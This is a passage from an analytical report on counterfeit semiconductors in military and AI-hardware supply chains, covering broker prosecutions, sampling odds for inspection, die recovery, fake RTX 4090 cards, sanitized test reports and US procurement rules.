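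The invented part numbers are harder to interpret. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply them, and GAO bought from four. It did not send these parts to SMT because there was no authentic version to compare them with. GAO says the vendors may have ignored the invalid portion of the number and sent the nearest real part. But Hillman had said vendors were willing to sell parts stamped with nonexistent numbers, and a vendor who ignored the invalid portion would not have stamped it on the part. GAO also requested a part number that was not based on any real part. One vendor offered to supply it, but GAO did not buy it.

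GAO warns that 16 purchases cannot show how common counterfeits are. Choosing the cheapest offers probably favored counterfeits, and two vendors with different names gave identical payment details, so there may have been fewer than 13 independent sellers. GAO did not report how many vendors saw the impossible requests and did not respond. It also reported no genuine parts among those it gave SMT, so the perfect score on visual inspection does not show how often SMT would reject a good part. None of the nine tests was electrical, so some or most of these chips might have worked.

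Federal agents later used the same trick on Rogelio Vasquez, a California broker who sold undercover agents 106 counterfeit chips in 2015 and 2016. Heinichen's *Independent Distributor Pleads Guilty to Supplying Counterfeits to US Military* reports that an agent asked for a date code that, according to Xilinx, had never existed, and that Vasquez then instructed the Chinese supplier to print it on the chips. The agents had the message containing this instruction, whereas GAO had seen only the request and the delivery.

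Vasquez had also emailed suppliers about how to relabel parts so that customers would not notice. Sharpe's 2011 claim that counterfeiters adapted to inspection had lacked such evidence from sellers. The emails concern only one broker, but they leave little doubt that Vasquez planned how to get past customers' checks.

Comparing a part's markings with the purchase order is a very weak test, because a seller who has read the order can mark the parts to match. The same is true of checking any label a seller can print, including the serial number on an AI server. The manufacturer's own records are much stronger evidence, if the manufacturer kept them and will answer the buyer's questions.

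### Two brokers who sold to the military

The parts GAO bought went to a laboratory, whereas VisionTech Components, a nine-employee broker in Clearwater, Florida, sold to real customers for years. In September 2010, prosecutors charged its owner, Shannon Wren, and its administrator, Stephanie McCloskey, in the first federal case over trafficking in counterfeit integrated circuits. McCloskey pleaded guilty and received 38 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011). Wren pleaded not guilty and died before trial.

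The government said VisionTech took in about $15.8 million from counterfeit chips between 2007 and 2009. The indictment lists sales that led to complaints. A California company bought 75 chips for Navy equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Another bought 1,500 for Raytheon's missile circuit boards, and a New York company bought 350 for a missile-defense radar. In each case the contractor got the chips through another firm, which put one more seller between the contractor and the false label. The indictment does not suggest that these particular chips reached weapons systems. The prosecutor told the court that VisionTech's transactions numbered in the thousands, and nobody had traced the others.

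VisionTech did little to make its chips look genuine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrator of Florida-based VisionTech Components, LLC Pleads Guilty* (2010) describes employees polishing dirty leads with large erasers. Wren had employees tell customers that the parts came from original manufacturers in Europe, but about 95% of the suppliers were in China and Hong Kong. The company sent customers signed certificates implying that it had an engineer or quality expert, but it employed neither.

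This was enough partly because intermediaries did so little inspection. *Counterfeit chips plague Pentagon weapons systems*, a Center for Public Integrity investigation based on court filings, cites a Commerce Department survey in which the vast majority of brokers and distributors relied on visual inspection. Visual inspection caught all 12 of GAO's deliveries, but SMT's inspectors examined the parts closely and knew what sanding marks and replated leads look like. A broker's visual inspection could be as little as a glance at the logo.

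The chips Raytheon meant to install in the targeting system of an anti-radar missile were already in assembled circuits when testing exposed them. Other customers had their chips tested and complained. VisionTech preferred to replace the goods but gave a refund if the customer insisted. Refunds came to just over $1 million in three years. Even if every refund was for a detected counterfeit, detection cost VisionTech only about 6% of its receipts. Rejecting a lot protected the buyer but didn't stop the seller from offering the next lot to someone else.

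Customs officers caught many of the chips as well. The Justice Department says that on 35 occasions VisionTech imported a total of about 59,540 chips with counterfeit marks, and the Center for Public Integrity reports 35 seizures at the border. The matching numbers suggest that customs stopped these chips. If so, it caught only a fraction of the trade, since the Justice Department also says VisionTech sold hundreds of thousands. The seizures did not end the business. Wren's lawyer argued that the company had never meant to buy counterfeits, and customs cut one fine from $124,530 to less than $19,000. The criminal case rested on the customers' complaints and two undercover purchases, in June 2009 and July 2010.

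Peter Picone, a Massachusetts broker who pleaded guilty in June 2014, ran a similar business from 2007 to 2012. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Importing and Selling Counterfeit Intergrated Circuits* reports that many customers refused anything but new chips from outside China, and that Picone told them his were new and European. The chips carried the false marks of about 35 manufacturers, and some went to contractors who Picone knew would supply them for nuclear submarines. Tests by the Navy and a contractor showed that someone had resurfaced the chips to change the date code and add the false marks.

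In a 2008 message quoted in the indictment, Picone wrote, "I have to buy China and risk fake parts to compete." *Feds*, a report on the charges in the Connecticut newspaper The Day, adds that customs seized nearly 14,000 counterfeit chips bound for one of Picone's companies between February 2007 and November 2011. Counterfeits were still reaching the submarine base at Groton in February 2012. One was for an alarm panel and another for a radio test, but it is unclear whether either was used aboard. *Prosecuting Peter Picone* reports that an employee had assured the customer that the company took the best steps possible to keep junk out of the market, "especially military."

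Both brokers claimed whatever date, grade or country the buyer had asked for. Both also stayed in business through years of seizures, probably because customs and customers dealt with each shipment separately. Picone was sentenced to 37 months in prison and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Sentenced to 37 Months in Prison*, ordered to pay $352,076 in restitution, to be shared among 31 chipmakers.

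### Genuine samples, counterfeit deliveries

A buyer who tests only a few parts relies on the rest being like them. In January 2009, VisionTech sold 2,000 chips as Motorola parts to a New York company that was supplying Alstom, a maker of high-speed trains. The buyer had warned Wren that lives would depend on the chips. According to the indictment, VisionTech first sent 13 chips that met the specifications, and then 1,987 counterfeits.

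L-3's memory chips arrived in much the same way. The Chinese supplier picked 18 chips and sent them to L-3's distributor, which had them tested. They were authentic. The supplier then delivered another 10,000, which L-3's rules at the time allowed it to accept without further tests.

In both cases the seller chose the sample, so testing that sample more thoroughly would not have helped. The 13 Motorola chips could have passed every test in the standard. Every chip in the second delivery was counterfeit, so a sample of even one chip from that delivery would have contained a counterfeit.

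Counterfeits can get mixed into a genuine lot without the seller planning it, as may have happened with ice-detection chips for the Navy's P-8A aircraft. BAE Systems hired Tandex, a California test company, to buy about 300 of the chips and screen them for counterfeits. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the other 250 or so without inspecting them. The purchases were spread over several months, so the first 50 may have come from a different delivery than the later ones.

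Sellers can also mix genuine and counterfeit parts in the same lot, which the Senate committee called "sprinkling." Factories often buy small parts on reels, and inspectors commonly test a few from the beginning, middle and end. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, described how a counterfeiter could splice genuine parts into those places. Levin said sophisticated counterfeiters may do this but gave no example, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the two sample switches. Inspectors can easily counter it by taking parts from places the seller cannot predict.

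Some lots are mixed without any such plan. In one of GAO's deliveries, SMT found two kinds of die under identical part numbers, and only one was wrong for the part. A relabeler who collects similar-looking chips from many old boards will produce lots like this by accident.

### The odds of catching one

Random selection deals with a seller who picks the sample, but it still leaves the inspector dependent on luck. Suppose a share p of a large lot is false. A part drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and n parts are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one fake is therefore

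1 − (1 − p)^n,

provided the test never misses. With 10% fakes, opening three parts catches one only 27% of the time. Examining 50 parts does so 99.5% of the time.

| Share of fakes in the lot | 3 parts tested | 50 parts tested | 119 parts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 39% | 70% |

The first and last columns correspond to the usual practice of examining 119 parts closely and opening three. If a lot is entirely counterfeit, as most of the counterfeit deliveries in the cases above probably were, opening one part would be enough to detect it. But a seller who mixes in enough genuine parts can make opening three nearly useless, while close examination of 119 remains a serious obstacle.

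The inspector could open more parts. For a 95% chance of finding a fake, the inspector would have to open 29 parts if 10% of the lot is fake, and 299 if 1% is. Opening a part destroys it, whereas a nondestructive test can cover the whole lot.

Forgers therefore gain most from mixing when only a destructive test can expose their parts. If a fraction p of the parts are fake and a buyer rejects the whole lot whenever a sample of n parts contains a fake, the fakes that get through average p(1 − p)^n of all parts delivered. At the mix that most favors the forger, this is about 10.5% when the buyer destructively tests three parts per lot and 0.7% when the buyer examines 50.

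An imperfect test on many parts can even be more likely to find a fake than a perfect test on a few. Suppose 10% of a lot is fake and a surface inspection detects only half of the fakes examined. Inspecting 50 parts still finds at least one fake 92% of the time, compared with 27% for opening three. This holds only if the misses are independent. The acetone-resistant coating made the swab test fail on every well-coated part, so swabbing 50 of them was no better than swabbing one. A forger who mixes lots therefore also needs fakes that pass all the nondestructive tests, or the inspector will find them by examining every part.

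To mix lots, the forger needs genuine parts, and those of a discontinued chip may be as scarce for the forger as for the buyer. Mixing should therefore be more attractive when the chip is still in production, or when the "genuine" parts are themselves salvaged chips with the right die.

Differences among parts can also reveal a mixed lot. SMT noticed seals of different colors in GAO's voltage regulators and found different revisions of the die under a single date code. The regulators' maker called it "very unusual" for one assembly lot to contain dies from two production runs. In one delivery of amplifiers, about half the samples had additional markings, and X-rays showed dies of different sizes.

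Such differences help an inspector decide which parts to open. In another delivery of the same amplifier, SMT chose five parts to open because their side markings were inconsistent. An inspector who sorts the whole lot by appearance and X-ray image, then opens one part from each group, can do much better than the 27% in the table. If the fakes look the same as the genuine parts in both checks, sorting can't separate them, so the inspector has to pick at random and the table's odds apply again.

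## Genuine dies in new packages

Decapsulation, the strongest physical test, exposed the 50 false Analog Devices amplifiers because the die inside was wrong. But it fails if the counterfeiter starts with the right die. In die recovery, someone takes a working die out of one package and puts it in another. An analyst who opens the second package finds the original manufacturer's logo and the right circuit.

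When the die is genuine, the false claim concerns its age, grade, package or history. ERAI's *Repackaging* describes the aim as disguising a part as one with a different package type and pin count. For example, a buyer may need a chip with two rows of pins when the only ones left have leads on all four sides. A ceramic package can also make a commercial chip look military-grade, and a new package can hide years of use. Nobody has sanded the new package and its leads have never been on a board, so solvent tests and lead inspections reveal little.

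The part number can be false even when the die is right, because manufacturers sell some dies as several products. Spory's *Increased High-Temperature Reliability and Package Hardening of Commercial Integrated Circuits* describes memory dies that transfer 8, 16 or 32 bits at a time, depending on which pads have wires. Some programmable chips in the same family also contain identical dies. An analyst can learn from a matching die who made the silicon, but not always which product it was.

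### Traces of the second package

When a factory connects a die, it often welds a thin gold wire to each metal pad, which leaves a small ball of gold on the pad. The ball remains after die recovery, and the simplest way to reconnect the die is to weld a new wire on top of it, forming a double bond. ERAI (2019) advises inspectors to look in X-ray images for double bonds throughout a lot, which are "not consistent with repair." A double bond in a single part is weaker evidence of die recovery, since the manufacturer may have repaired a bad connection.

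A more careful workshop removes the old ball but may then have to restore the pad. Spory's company, Global Circuit Innovations (GCI) of Colorado, plates the pads with nickel and a thin layer of gold or palladium. If the factory had bonded its wires directly to aluminum, a cross-section would show the extra metal. i3 Electronics' page *Die Extraction and Reassembly* shows old bonds ground down to flat surfaces of equal height. Whichever method the workshop uses, its pads differ from the factory's, but an analyst who opens the package only to read the die markings could miss the difference.

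The new package may also be made of the wrong materials. A die sits on a lead frame, the metal structure that also forms the leads, inside a plastic called mold compound. X-rays show the shape of the lead frame, and infrared spectroscopy distinguishes plastics by the wavelengths they absorb. ERAI warns of cheap fillers and flame retardants in the plastic, missing or misaligned wires, contamination on the die, and cracks in the thin layer that protects the circuit. These faults come from poor tools, materials and handling, so a well-equipped workshop could avoid most of them.

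A recovered die may also be too old for the date on its package. Manufacturers sometimes revise their dies, and a part with the earlier version should not carry a date code from after the revision. Analysts usually have to open a part to identify the die version, but some chips contain an identification code that a tester can read electrically. Reading the code leaves the part intact, so an inspector can check every part in a lot. ERAI treats different version numbers within a supposedly uniform lot as a warning sign.

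Cracks are harder to interpret. *Detection of Counterfeit Semiconductors* (Warad, Sangthamma and colleagues) describes two parts that the electronics manufacturer Celestica bought from a broker in 2008. One had a combination of name and year that the original manufacturer had never produced, and its die had an old design year. The other looked normal from outside. X-rays showed suspicious white lines that were a normal part of the package design, but ultrasound revealed gaps, and a cross-section showed cracks at the sides of the die.

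Warad and colleagues call these cracks a clear sign of counterfeiting, but write only that the parts "might have been" reclaimed from discarded electronics. The second wording fits the evidence better, since bad handling can crack genuine parts too. The cracks were in the plastic, so a counterfeiter who moved the die to a new package would have left them behind.

### An examination at Northrop Grumman

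Goetz and Varma's *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* describes an examination at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman that shows how hard it is to prove die recovery. Two circuit boards for an antenna had failed a test because a memory chip could not write to certain addresses at full speed. Northrop Grumman had bought the chip from an approved broker. Its engineers compared one authentic chip with 15 suspect chips, the ones mentioned earlier whose defects could have come from pre-tinning.

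The manufacturer had no record of the lot number on the broker's parts. Their leads were 12 thousandths of an inch wide, compared with 14.5 on the authentic part. X-rays showed that one of the broker's deliveries had the same lead frame as the authentic part, but another, three months later, had a different one. Ultrasound showed large gaps between the metal and the plastic in the chips with the different frame.

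The engineers opened the packages and found two kinds of die. Goetz and Varma did not consider this proof of counterfeiting, because a manufacturer may shrink a die without changing the product. But the unfamiliar die was an earlier revision, and the date codes indicated that it and its lead frame came from a part made two years earlier. The manufacturer, which had made the two kinds of die in 1999 and 2001, confirmed that parts with the larger die should have had a different part number.

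The package surfaces also differed. The markings were smooth on the authentic part but rough on the broker's, where glass beads from the plastic showed. Infrared spectroscopy indicated a different material, possibly a false coat. An outside laboratory noticed several die configurations during electrical testing, but few of the chips failed.

Northrop Grumman's review board concluded that only some of the broker's chips were suspect, and it could not determine whether someone had repackaged the dies. I think ruling out relabeling here would be a mistake.

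An old chip of the earlier revision, given a false coat and the current part number, would still have the older die and lead frame in their original plastic. That would explain every difference the engineers found, even if no one had moved a die. The bonds might have shown whether someone had, since a die still in its first package should have only single bonds, but Goetz and Varma do not report examining them for this purpose.

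They also report that the authorized distributor had removed the manufacturer's labels, while the broker had kept the original numbers, so the suspect chips were easier to check against the manufacturer's database than the authentic one. Northrop Grumman scrapped the chips. VisionTech was apparently the broker, because Goetz and Varma quote the government's charges over 350 chips for a missile-defense radar, and those charges were part of the VisionTech case.

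### The legal trade

Several companies openly recover dies for customers who can no longer buy a chip in the package they need. The company removes the old package, cleans or replates the pads, mounts the die in a new package, often ceramic, and tests the result. Spory says the chemical and mechanical steps are no more aggressive than those used to fabricate the chip. Oil companies were early customers because electronics in a deep well must withstand temperatures that destroy ordinary plastic parts.

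The US Air Force became interested because it often needs discontinued military chips whose commercial versions are still on sale. Heale's *Technology Transition Candidate* reports that Jeffrey Sillart, an engineer in the F-16 program office, learned of the process at an industry conference and found that nobody had tested it for military parts. Sillart worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory on a $692,000 test, which the process passed. A project then remade an amplifier for an aircraft radio in 90 days for $10,000, whereas a redesign would have taken years and cost an estimated $2 million.

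The $10,000 probably leaves out much of the cost of qualifying a part. GCI/Force's *Advances in Die Extraction and Re-Packaging for Obsolete Semiconductors*, a presentation by GCI and its British partner, reports a $2.75 million Air Force contract to build and qualify 20 to 25 types of chip. That is $110,000 to $137,500 per type, still far below $2 million. Heale reports 13 circuits modified and 12 more under way. Heale also reports possible savings of $100 million a year, with some estimates as high as $2 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. The Air Force continued to invest, and a 2019 award listed by Inknowvation paid GCI to work on automating the process for aircraft such as the F-16, F-15 and C-130.

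Not every die survives the process and the tests that follow. *Chip Recovery “ChiPR” Product* (Lanning and Spory, 2015) describes a batch of 154 commercial amplifiers that yielded 122 finished military-grade parts. Ten of the missing parts had gone to a separate inspection, but 17 failed an electrical test at room temperature. Lanning and Spory attribute the failures to the commercial grade of the original chips, which is plausible because a military grade can have tighter limits even at room temperature. However, Lanning and Spory give no measurements from before extraction that would rule out damage.

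Lanning and Spory's best-known claim is that pull test results for the new bonds are "nearly indistinguishable" from those before extraction. In a bond pull test, a hook pulls on the wire until something breaks, and the tester records the force in grams. The table gives their figures, followed by Spory's for replated pads. The last column is the average minus three standard deviations, a level that nearly all bonds should exceed. The military minimum on the slides is 3.0 grams.

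| Bonds tested | Average | Average minus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Original bonds, Lanning and Spory | – | 4.37 g |
| New bonds on old ones, two sets | – | 5.08 g and 4.34 g |
| Original bonds, Spory | 7.15 g | 4.06 g |
| New bonds on replated pads | 13.30 g | 8.74 g |
| The same after 2,000 hours at 250 °C | 10.91 g | 8.65 g |

Each of Spory's figures comes from only 16 measurements, and the company that did the work also sells it. Still, the improvement from replating is large. Even if the true spread were 50% wider than Spory measured, the strength of the new bonds on replated pads would exceed 6 grams. GCI also heated ordinary plastic parts for comparison, and their bonds lost all their strength within the same 2,000 hours.

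New bonds placed on old ones are "nearly indistinguishable" only in strength, so a pull test would probably not identify a die that has them, but a microscope would show the two layers. Spory notes that most military assembly rules do not accept such bonds, which is one reason to replate the pads. Replated pads are easier to recognize in a pull test because their bonds are much stronger than the original ones.

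### Repair or fraud

The US defense procurement rule that Goetz and Varma quote defines a counterfeit as an unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution or alteration that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an "authentic, unmodified" part. A company that tells the buyer that the die was recovered makes no such claim. Lanning and Spory promise that all correspondence, including the final quote, states that the product contains an extracted die. GCI also replaces the original maker's prefix in the part number, so an IDT7201 memory chip becomes a GCI7201. The same die in the same ceramic package would be a counterfeit if a seller knowingly sold it as an original IDT part.

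An inspector therefore cannot tell from the die and its bonds alone whether a part with a recovered die is fraudulent. A double bond shows that someone reconnected the die, but the inspector needs the markings and sales documents to know what the seller disclosed. The die's source also matters, because a genuine die from a scrapped board could have years of wear. GCI knew the history of the donor parts it used in the military tests because it had bought them from authorized distributors.

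Disclosure can also get lost when a part changes hands. GCI and its partner reported more than 100,000 of their parts in use by about 2017. If a recycler pulls one from an old board, the next buyer won't see the quote that disclosed the recovered die. The GCI prefix stays on the package unless someone sands it off, so it protects later buyers better than the paperwork does.

Some buyers refuse altered parts even when the seller discloses the change. Leon Hamiter, a consulting engineer whose organization certifies distributors of obsolete parts, told McHale that the certification program does not even allow new solder on the leads.

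### How common the fraud is

Nobody has published a count of counterfeits with recovered dies. Hamiter said in 2015 that there was a focus on parts with dies from scrap boards or similar stocks, but gave no numbers. Cofactr, which sells parts-supply services, calls repackaging one of the two oldest ways to fake a component and says it still goes on, but also gives no data. ERAI's definition and checklist show that inspectors take the method seriously, though a checklist can include rare faults.

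The usual categories of counterfeit do not help either. Guin and colleagues list seven, but none is specifically for recovered dies, so a laboratory might report one as recycled or relabeled. In the Northrop Grumman case, even seven methods of analysis could not distinguish repackaging from simpler fraud.

Repackaging is probably uncommon because it costs more than relabeling. A relabeler needs sandpaper, a coating and a way to print, while a repackager also has to extract the die, connect its wires and build a package around it. Hamiter called such efforts expensive. They make most sense when the package itself is scarce or valuable, as with ceramic military parts, or when buyers have become good at finding sanded surfaces, though the cases in the previous section suggest that many had not.

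But inspectors probably miss these parts more often than most other counterfeits. In an interview with SMT007 Magazine, ERAI's representative advised buyers to check the die inside a part because clones may pass incoming tests. A buyer who follows that advice and finds the right die has little reason to look further. Hamiter also suspected that authentic dies came from stolen designs or extra production at a chip factory. Those dies would never have been packaged before, so they would have no double bonds. Die recovery probably accounts for a small share of counterfeits, but it is quite uncertain how small.

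### Graphics processors on new boards

More recent evidence of salvage comes from the trade in graphics processors. In Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters visited Chinese repair shops that take processors from dead graphics cards, including models under US export controls. The shops rebuild the cards by hand, some with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One technician did not consider it difficult to remove a processor and replace its solder balls.

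A shop that transfers a processor to a new board moves the die together with its substrate, the small board on which the factory mounted it. This is easier than recovering a bare die and leaves the original connections alone, so inspectors won't find double bonds. The new solder balls and the unfamiliar board are better evidence. Gamers Nexus describes the businesses as ordinary repair shops, and a seller would want to advertise the extra memory. But the reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped cards and shipped the processors to Chinese companies, in violation of export law. The original boards and their labels can stay in the United States when only the processors are shipped.

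Counterfeit cards often have the opposite fault, with the wrong processor in an otherwise convincing card. TechSpot describes a card sold as Nvidia's RTX 4090 that contained a chip from the older RTX 3090 series. The two chips are nearly the same size and have compatible connections, so the older one fits on the board. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* reports that the three fake cards also held older Nvidia chips. Signs of the fraud included the color of the substrate and a metal frame that was not fully attached.

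Other sellers used fake dies instead of working chips. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on a broken RTX 4090, bought for about $222, whose die was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* described a more careful fake. A customer had bought a board to repair and sent it to a Russian specialist, who found a fake die and fake memory chips. The board came without a cooler, which made it hard to test before the purchase.

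HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026) adds that the soldering was professional, but the substrate had the wrong color and surface, and the memory was an older type. Tom's Hardware describes the die as a dummy, but HardverFokusz.hu says the design was probably based on an RTX 3090 Ti. If so, the die may have been genuine Nvidia silicon with false markings, as in the cards TechSpot described.

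Both of the 2026 fakes were sold as broken, so the buyers did not expect them to run and the forger only had to make them look right. An inspector in a data center can ask the operator to run the chips, which would expose a plastic die immediately and an older chip by its performance. A genuine processor salvaged from another card could pass this test.

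## Forged certificates and test reports

A working processor with the right die can still be second-hand, stolen or resold without a license, and no test of the silicon will show who has owned it. Buyers have to rely on documents for that, above all the certificate of conformance. In it, the seller normally lists the purchase order, part number, manufacturer, quantity, and date and lot codes, and declares that the parts meet the order's requirements. The person who signs it for the seller is often responsible for quality.

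How far a buyer can rely on the signature depends on what the signer can know about the parts. The original manufacturer made and tested them. An authorized distributor received them from the manufacturer and can pass on the manufacturer's certificate with its own. A broker three sales later knows only who sold it the parts. Its certificate is useful mainly if it comes with those of all the earlier sellers, so that the buyer can trace the parts back through each sale to the factory. The trade calls this traceability.

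One false statement early in the supply chain makes all the later ones wrong, even if everyone else is honest. The Senate Armed Services Committee traced transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter back through six sellers. Huajie Electronics of Shenzhen sold them to Pivotal, a British distributor, which sold them to E-Warehouse in California. Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts bought them in 2008 and later sent them for scrap, in a 72-pound mixture of surplus parts, to TCG, which recycles and sells electronics. TCG saw what looked like the original packaging and sold the transistors as new to Texas Spectrum, which built them into filters for Raytheon.

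Any of the middle firms could have certified in good faith that it was passing on Fairchild transistors, because the packaging was labeled Fairchild. Fairchild told the committee in October 2011 that it believed the transistors were not its own. By then, TCG had offered parts from the same lot to another customer, and an independent laboratory had also called them suspect. TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum about the laboratory's finding.

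A long chain of sellers is reliable only if each seller is very reliable. If each of six sellers independently has a 5% chance of passing on a false statement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. A buyer who investigates only the last seller leaves the other five unchecked.

Raytheon required its suppliers to certify in writing that parts were authentic and came from authorized sources. Its vice president for supply chain operations, Vivek Kamath, told the senators that this gave limited protection because it depended on the supplier having reliable information and being committed to avoiding counterfeits. Texas Spectrum had not asked for the permission Raytheon required for purchases outside authorized channels.

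The US Missile Defense Agency visited 51 independent distributors and rated 61% of them a moderate or high risk. Its director, Patrick O'Reilly, attributed the ratings to the distributors' accounting methods, inventory accuracy and paper trails for proving that parts were authentic. Even an honest distributor can't certify a lot's history if it doesn't know which of its shelves the lot came from.

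### Hong Dark's chips

Hong Dark Electronic Trade, a recycling and parts company in Shenzhen, was the largest source of suspect parts that the Senate inquiry found. According to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Suspends Broker Over Counterfeit Parts*, the US Air Force attributed about 84,000 suspect parts in the military supply chain to Hong Dark and suspended it from government business. The parts went through Global IC Trading Group, a California distributor, to L-3, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and others. IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) lists collision-avoidance systems for the Global Hawk drone, a guided artillery shell and a submarine imaging system among the equipment they were intended for.

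The 84,000 parts may not all be counterfeit. L-3's head of procurement, Ralph DeNino, said his company regarded some untested parts as suspect only because Hong Dark had supplied them, and the Air Force's total may include such parts.

The best-documented part of this trade concerns the cockpit displays of the C-27J transport aircraft. The chips passed through these companies:

| Company | Role | What it relied on |
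|---|---|---|
| Hong Dark | Supplier in Shenzhen | Unknown |
| Global IC | Independent distributor | Laboratory tests of sample chips |
| L-3 Display Systems | Maker of the displays | Test reports, and Global IC's status as an approved distributor |
| Alenia Aeronautica and L-3 Integrated Systems | Aircraft maker and prime contractor | Tests of the finished equipment |

L-3 discovered two counterfeits from this source. The first involved chips marked as made by Lattice, which came with a test report listing them as authentic. L-3 sent the chips to another firm to have their leads coated with fresh solder. It learned they were counterfeit only because that firm had difficulty with the work and proposed a different method, which led L-3 to ask the manufacturer about the part.

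The second was the Samsung memory chip whose failure rate had tripled. A laboratory had called it authentic too, but Hong Dark had chosen the 18 chips it received, so the laboratory may have been right about those. SMT Corp.'s *Component Inspection Analysis* (2010) describes two chips removed from failed circuit boards. They passed X-ray imaging, the lead-finish analysis and the die examination, which found Samsung dies dated 1993. But acetone removed a black coating and exposed scratches, and the packages were about 2.6 mm thick, above the 2.25 mm maximum in Samsung's data sheet. The date code indicated production in 2008, which the 1993 dies don't contradict, because a die's date usually refers to the design.

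In November 2010, when L-3 knew that both counterfeits had come from Hong Dark, Global IC warned it about a third lot. L-3 had used three of the 89 chips in that lot. It quarantined the other 86 but did not test any until the committee's staff asked about them almost a year later, and they turned out to be suspect as well.

L-3 also failed to ask what else Hong Dark had supplied until October 20, 2011. Global IC answered the next day. Hong Dark had supplied more than 28,000 parts in about 30 shipments in 2009 and 2010, and at least 14,000 of those parts had already been identified as suspect. Global IC's records were evidently good enough to trace every shipment back to Shenzhen, and L-3 could have used them to protect itself eleven months earlier if someone had requested them.

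Warnings about the chips moved along the supply chain as poorly as the certificates had. L-3 Display Systems told its direct customer, Alenia, in December 2010, and four days later filed a report with GIDEP, the database government and industry use to share such alerts. Alenia did not tell the prime contractor, L-3 Integrated Systems, which was a sister division of L-3 Display Systems but heard about the chips from Senate investigators. The Air Force learned in September 2011 that the chips were in its C-27Js, two of which were in Afghanistan.

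DeNino said the C-27J's maintenance records showed no abnormal failures due to the suspect parts, and partly credited the tests at each stage of assembly. Such tests can keep most bad chips out of an aircraft without supporting the certificate's claim that the chips are new.

### A laboratory report in two versions

Hong Dark's customers received test reports that were either inaccurate or accurate only for chips other than the ones they were sold. Rogelio Vasquez, the California broker who had ordered an impossible date code from a supplier, went further and had the test report itself changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Orange County Electronics Distributor Charged with Selling Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* announced a 30-count indictment against Vasquez, the owner of PRB Logics. He pleaded guilty to four of the charges in January 2019.

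In the plea agreement, Vasquez admitted telling a testing laboratory in China to write two versions of each report. One gave the accurate results. The other, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, was a "sanitized version" that left out the visual inspection and the marking tests, which would have shown that the chips were used or relabeled.

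A report like this can mislead a buyer without containing a false statement. For example, if SMT had left the visual inspection and the solvent test out of its report on the chips it examined for L-3, the only remaining failure would have been the package measurements. The chips passed every other test, including the die examination, which a buyer would probably trust most.

Vasquez deceived his customers and the users further down the supply chain. In August 2012 he sold counterfeits to a defense subcontractor, which supplied them to a contractor, and they ended up in a classified Air Force weapon system. He admitted selling more than 9,000 chips in seven years, and agreed to forfeit another 169,148 counterfeit chips that agents had seized.

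Snider's *Evaluating Risk* says the scheme began in July 2009 or earlier and the investigation began in 2015, so the scheme ran for about six years before it was investigated. The evidence came from the undercover purchases and the seller's messages to suppliers. Without the full versions for comparison, the sanitized reports would have been hard to recognize as sanitized.

A buyer can make such omissions easier to notice by requiring a fixed report form, on which a missing solvent test would stand out. SMT's form lists ten kinds of test, and the lines for the four that SMT did not perform on L-3's chips are blank. The Trace engineers' objection that counterfeiters learn from fixed test lists what to evade applies only if the seller sees the list. The buyer can keep it from the seller by choosing the laboratory, sending it the list and receiving the report directly.

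A later case involved no chain of brokers. Steve Kim of California sold more than $3.5 million worth of fan assemblies to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military. Some were counterfeit, and others were used or surplus fans that he passed off as new, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics*. He received three and a half years in prison. Shortening the chain reduces opportunities for error, but it doesn't protect buyers from a dishonest seller.

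### Section 818 and approved sources

Congress responded to the Senate hearing within eight weeks with Section 818 of the defense authorization act for 2012, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011. If a part is in production or in stock, Section 818 requires contractors to buy it from the original manufacturer, an authorized dealer, or a trusted supplier that buys exclusively from those two. According to IndustryWeek, contractors who suspect a counterfeit must report it in writing to the government and to GIDEP within 60 days. The act also required the Defense Department to issue guidance on tracing parts and on suspending suppliers that repeatedly failed to catch counterfeits.

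The reporting duty addressed underreporting. Most of the 1,800 cases the inquiry collected had apparently never been reported to the Defense Department or the police. L-3 had used GIDEP only some of the time, and Boeing had filed no report on the ice-detection chips. Kamath pointed out that the value of such a database depends on how well its members use it. Without reports, a seller like VisionTech could move on to other customers.

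The department's procurement rule on sources followed in 2016. It requires a contractor that did not get a part from the manufacturer or an authorized supplier to have a process for tracing the part back to the manufacturer. A contractor that can't trace a part may still use it, but becomes responsible for inspecting, testing and authenticating it. For those parts, the rule relies on physical tests, which have their own weaknesses.

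Preferring authorized sources is sensible. All seven incidents that the Missile Defense Agency had found since 2006, involving about 1,300 parts, came from unauthorized distributors. The agency looked hardest at those distributors, though, so its record doesn't show that the authorized ones were free of counterfeits. WSC (2014), a white paper from the World Semiconductor Council, overstates the evidence by calling authorized sources the only way to ensure authenticity. The council represents chipmakers, which profit when buyers avoid the open market.

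The rule helps least with obsolete parts, which made up most of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025. Some companies still stock obsolete parts or make them under license. For the rest, a contractor must find a seller it trusts, again relying largely on certificates and past deliveries. L-3 had trusted Global IC on that basis. During 2011, L-3 cut its list of approved independent distributors from 16 to four, which made the distributors easier to monitor.

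L-3 later became part of L3Harris, whose *Counterfeit Parts Prevention* (2021) teaches the company's suppliers about traceability and the procurement rules. Such training can reduce honest mistakes, but Vasquez was selling counterfeits before section 818 and continued for more than four years after it became law.

### Asking the manufacturer

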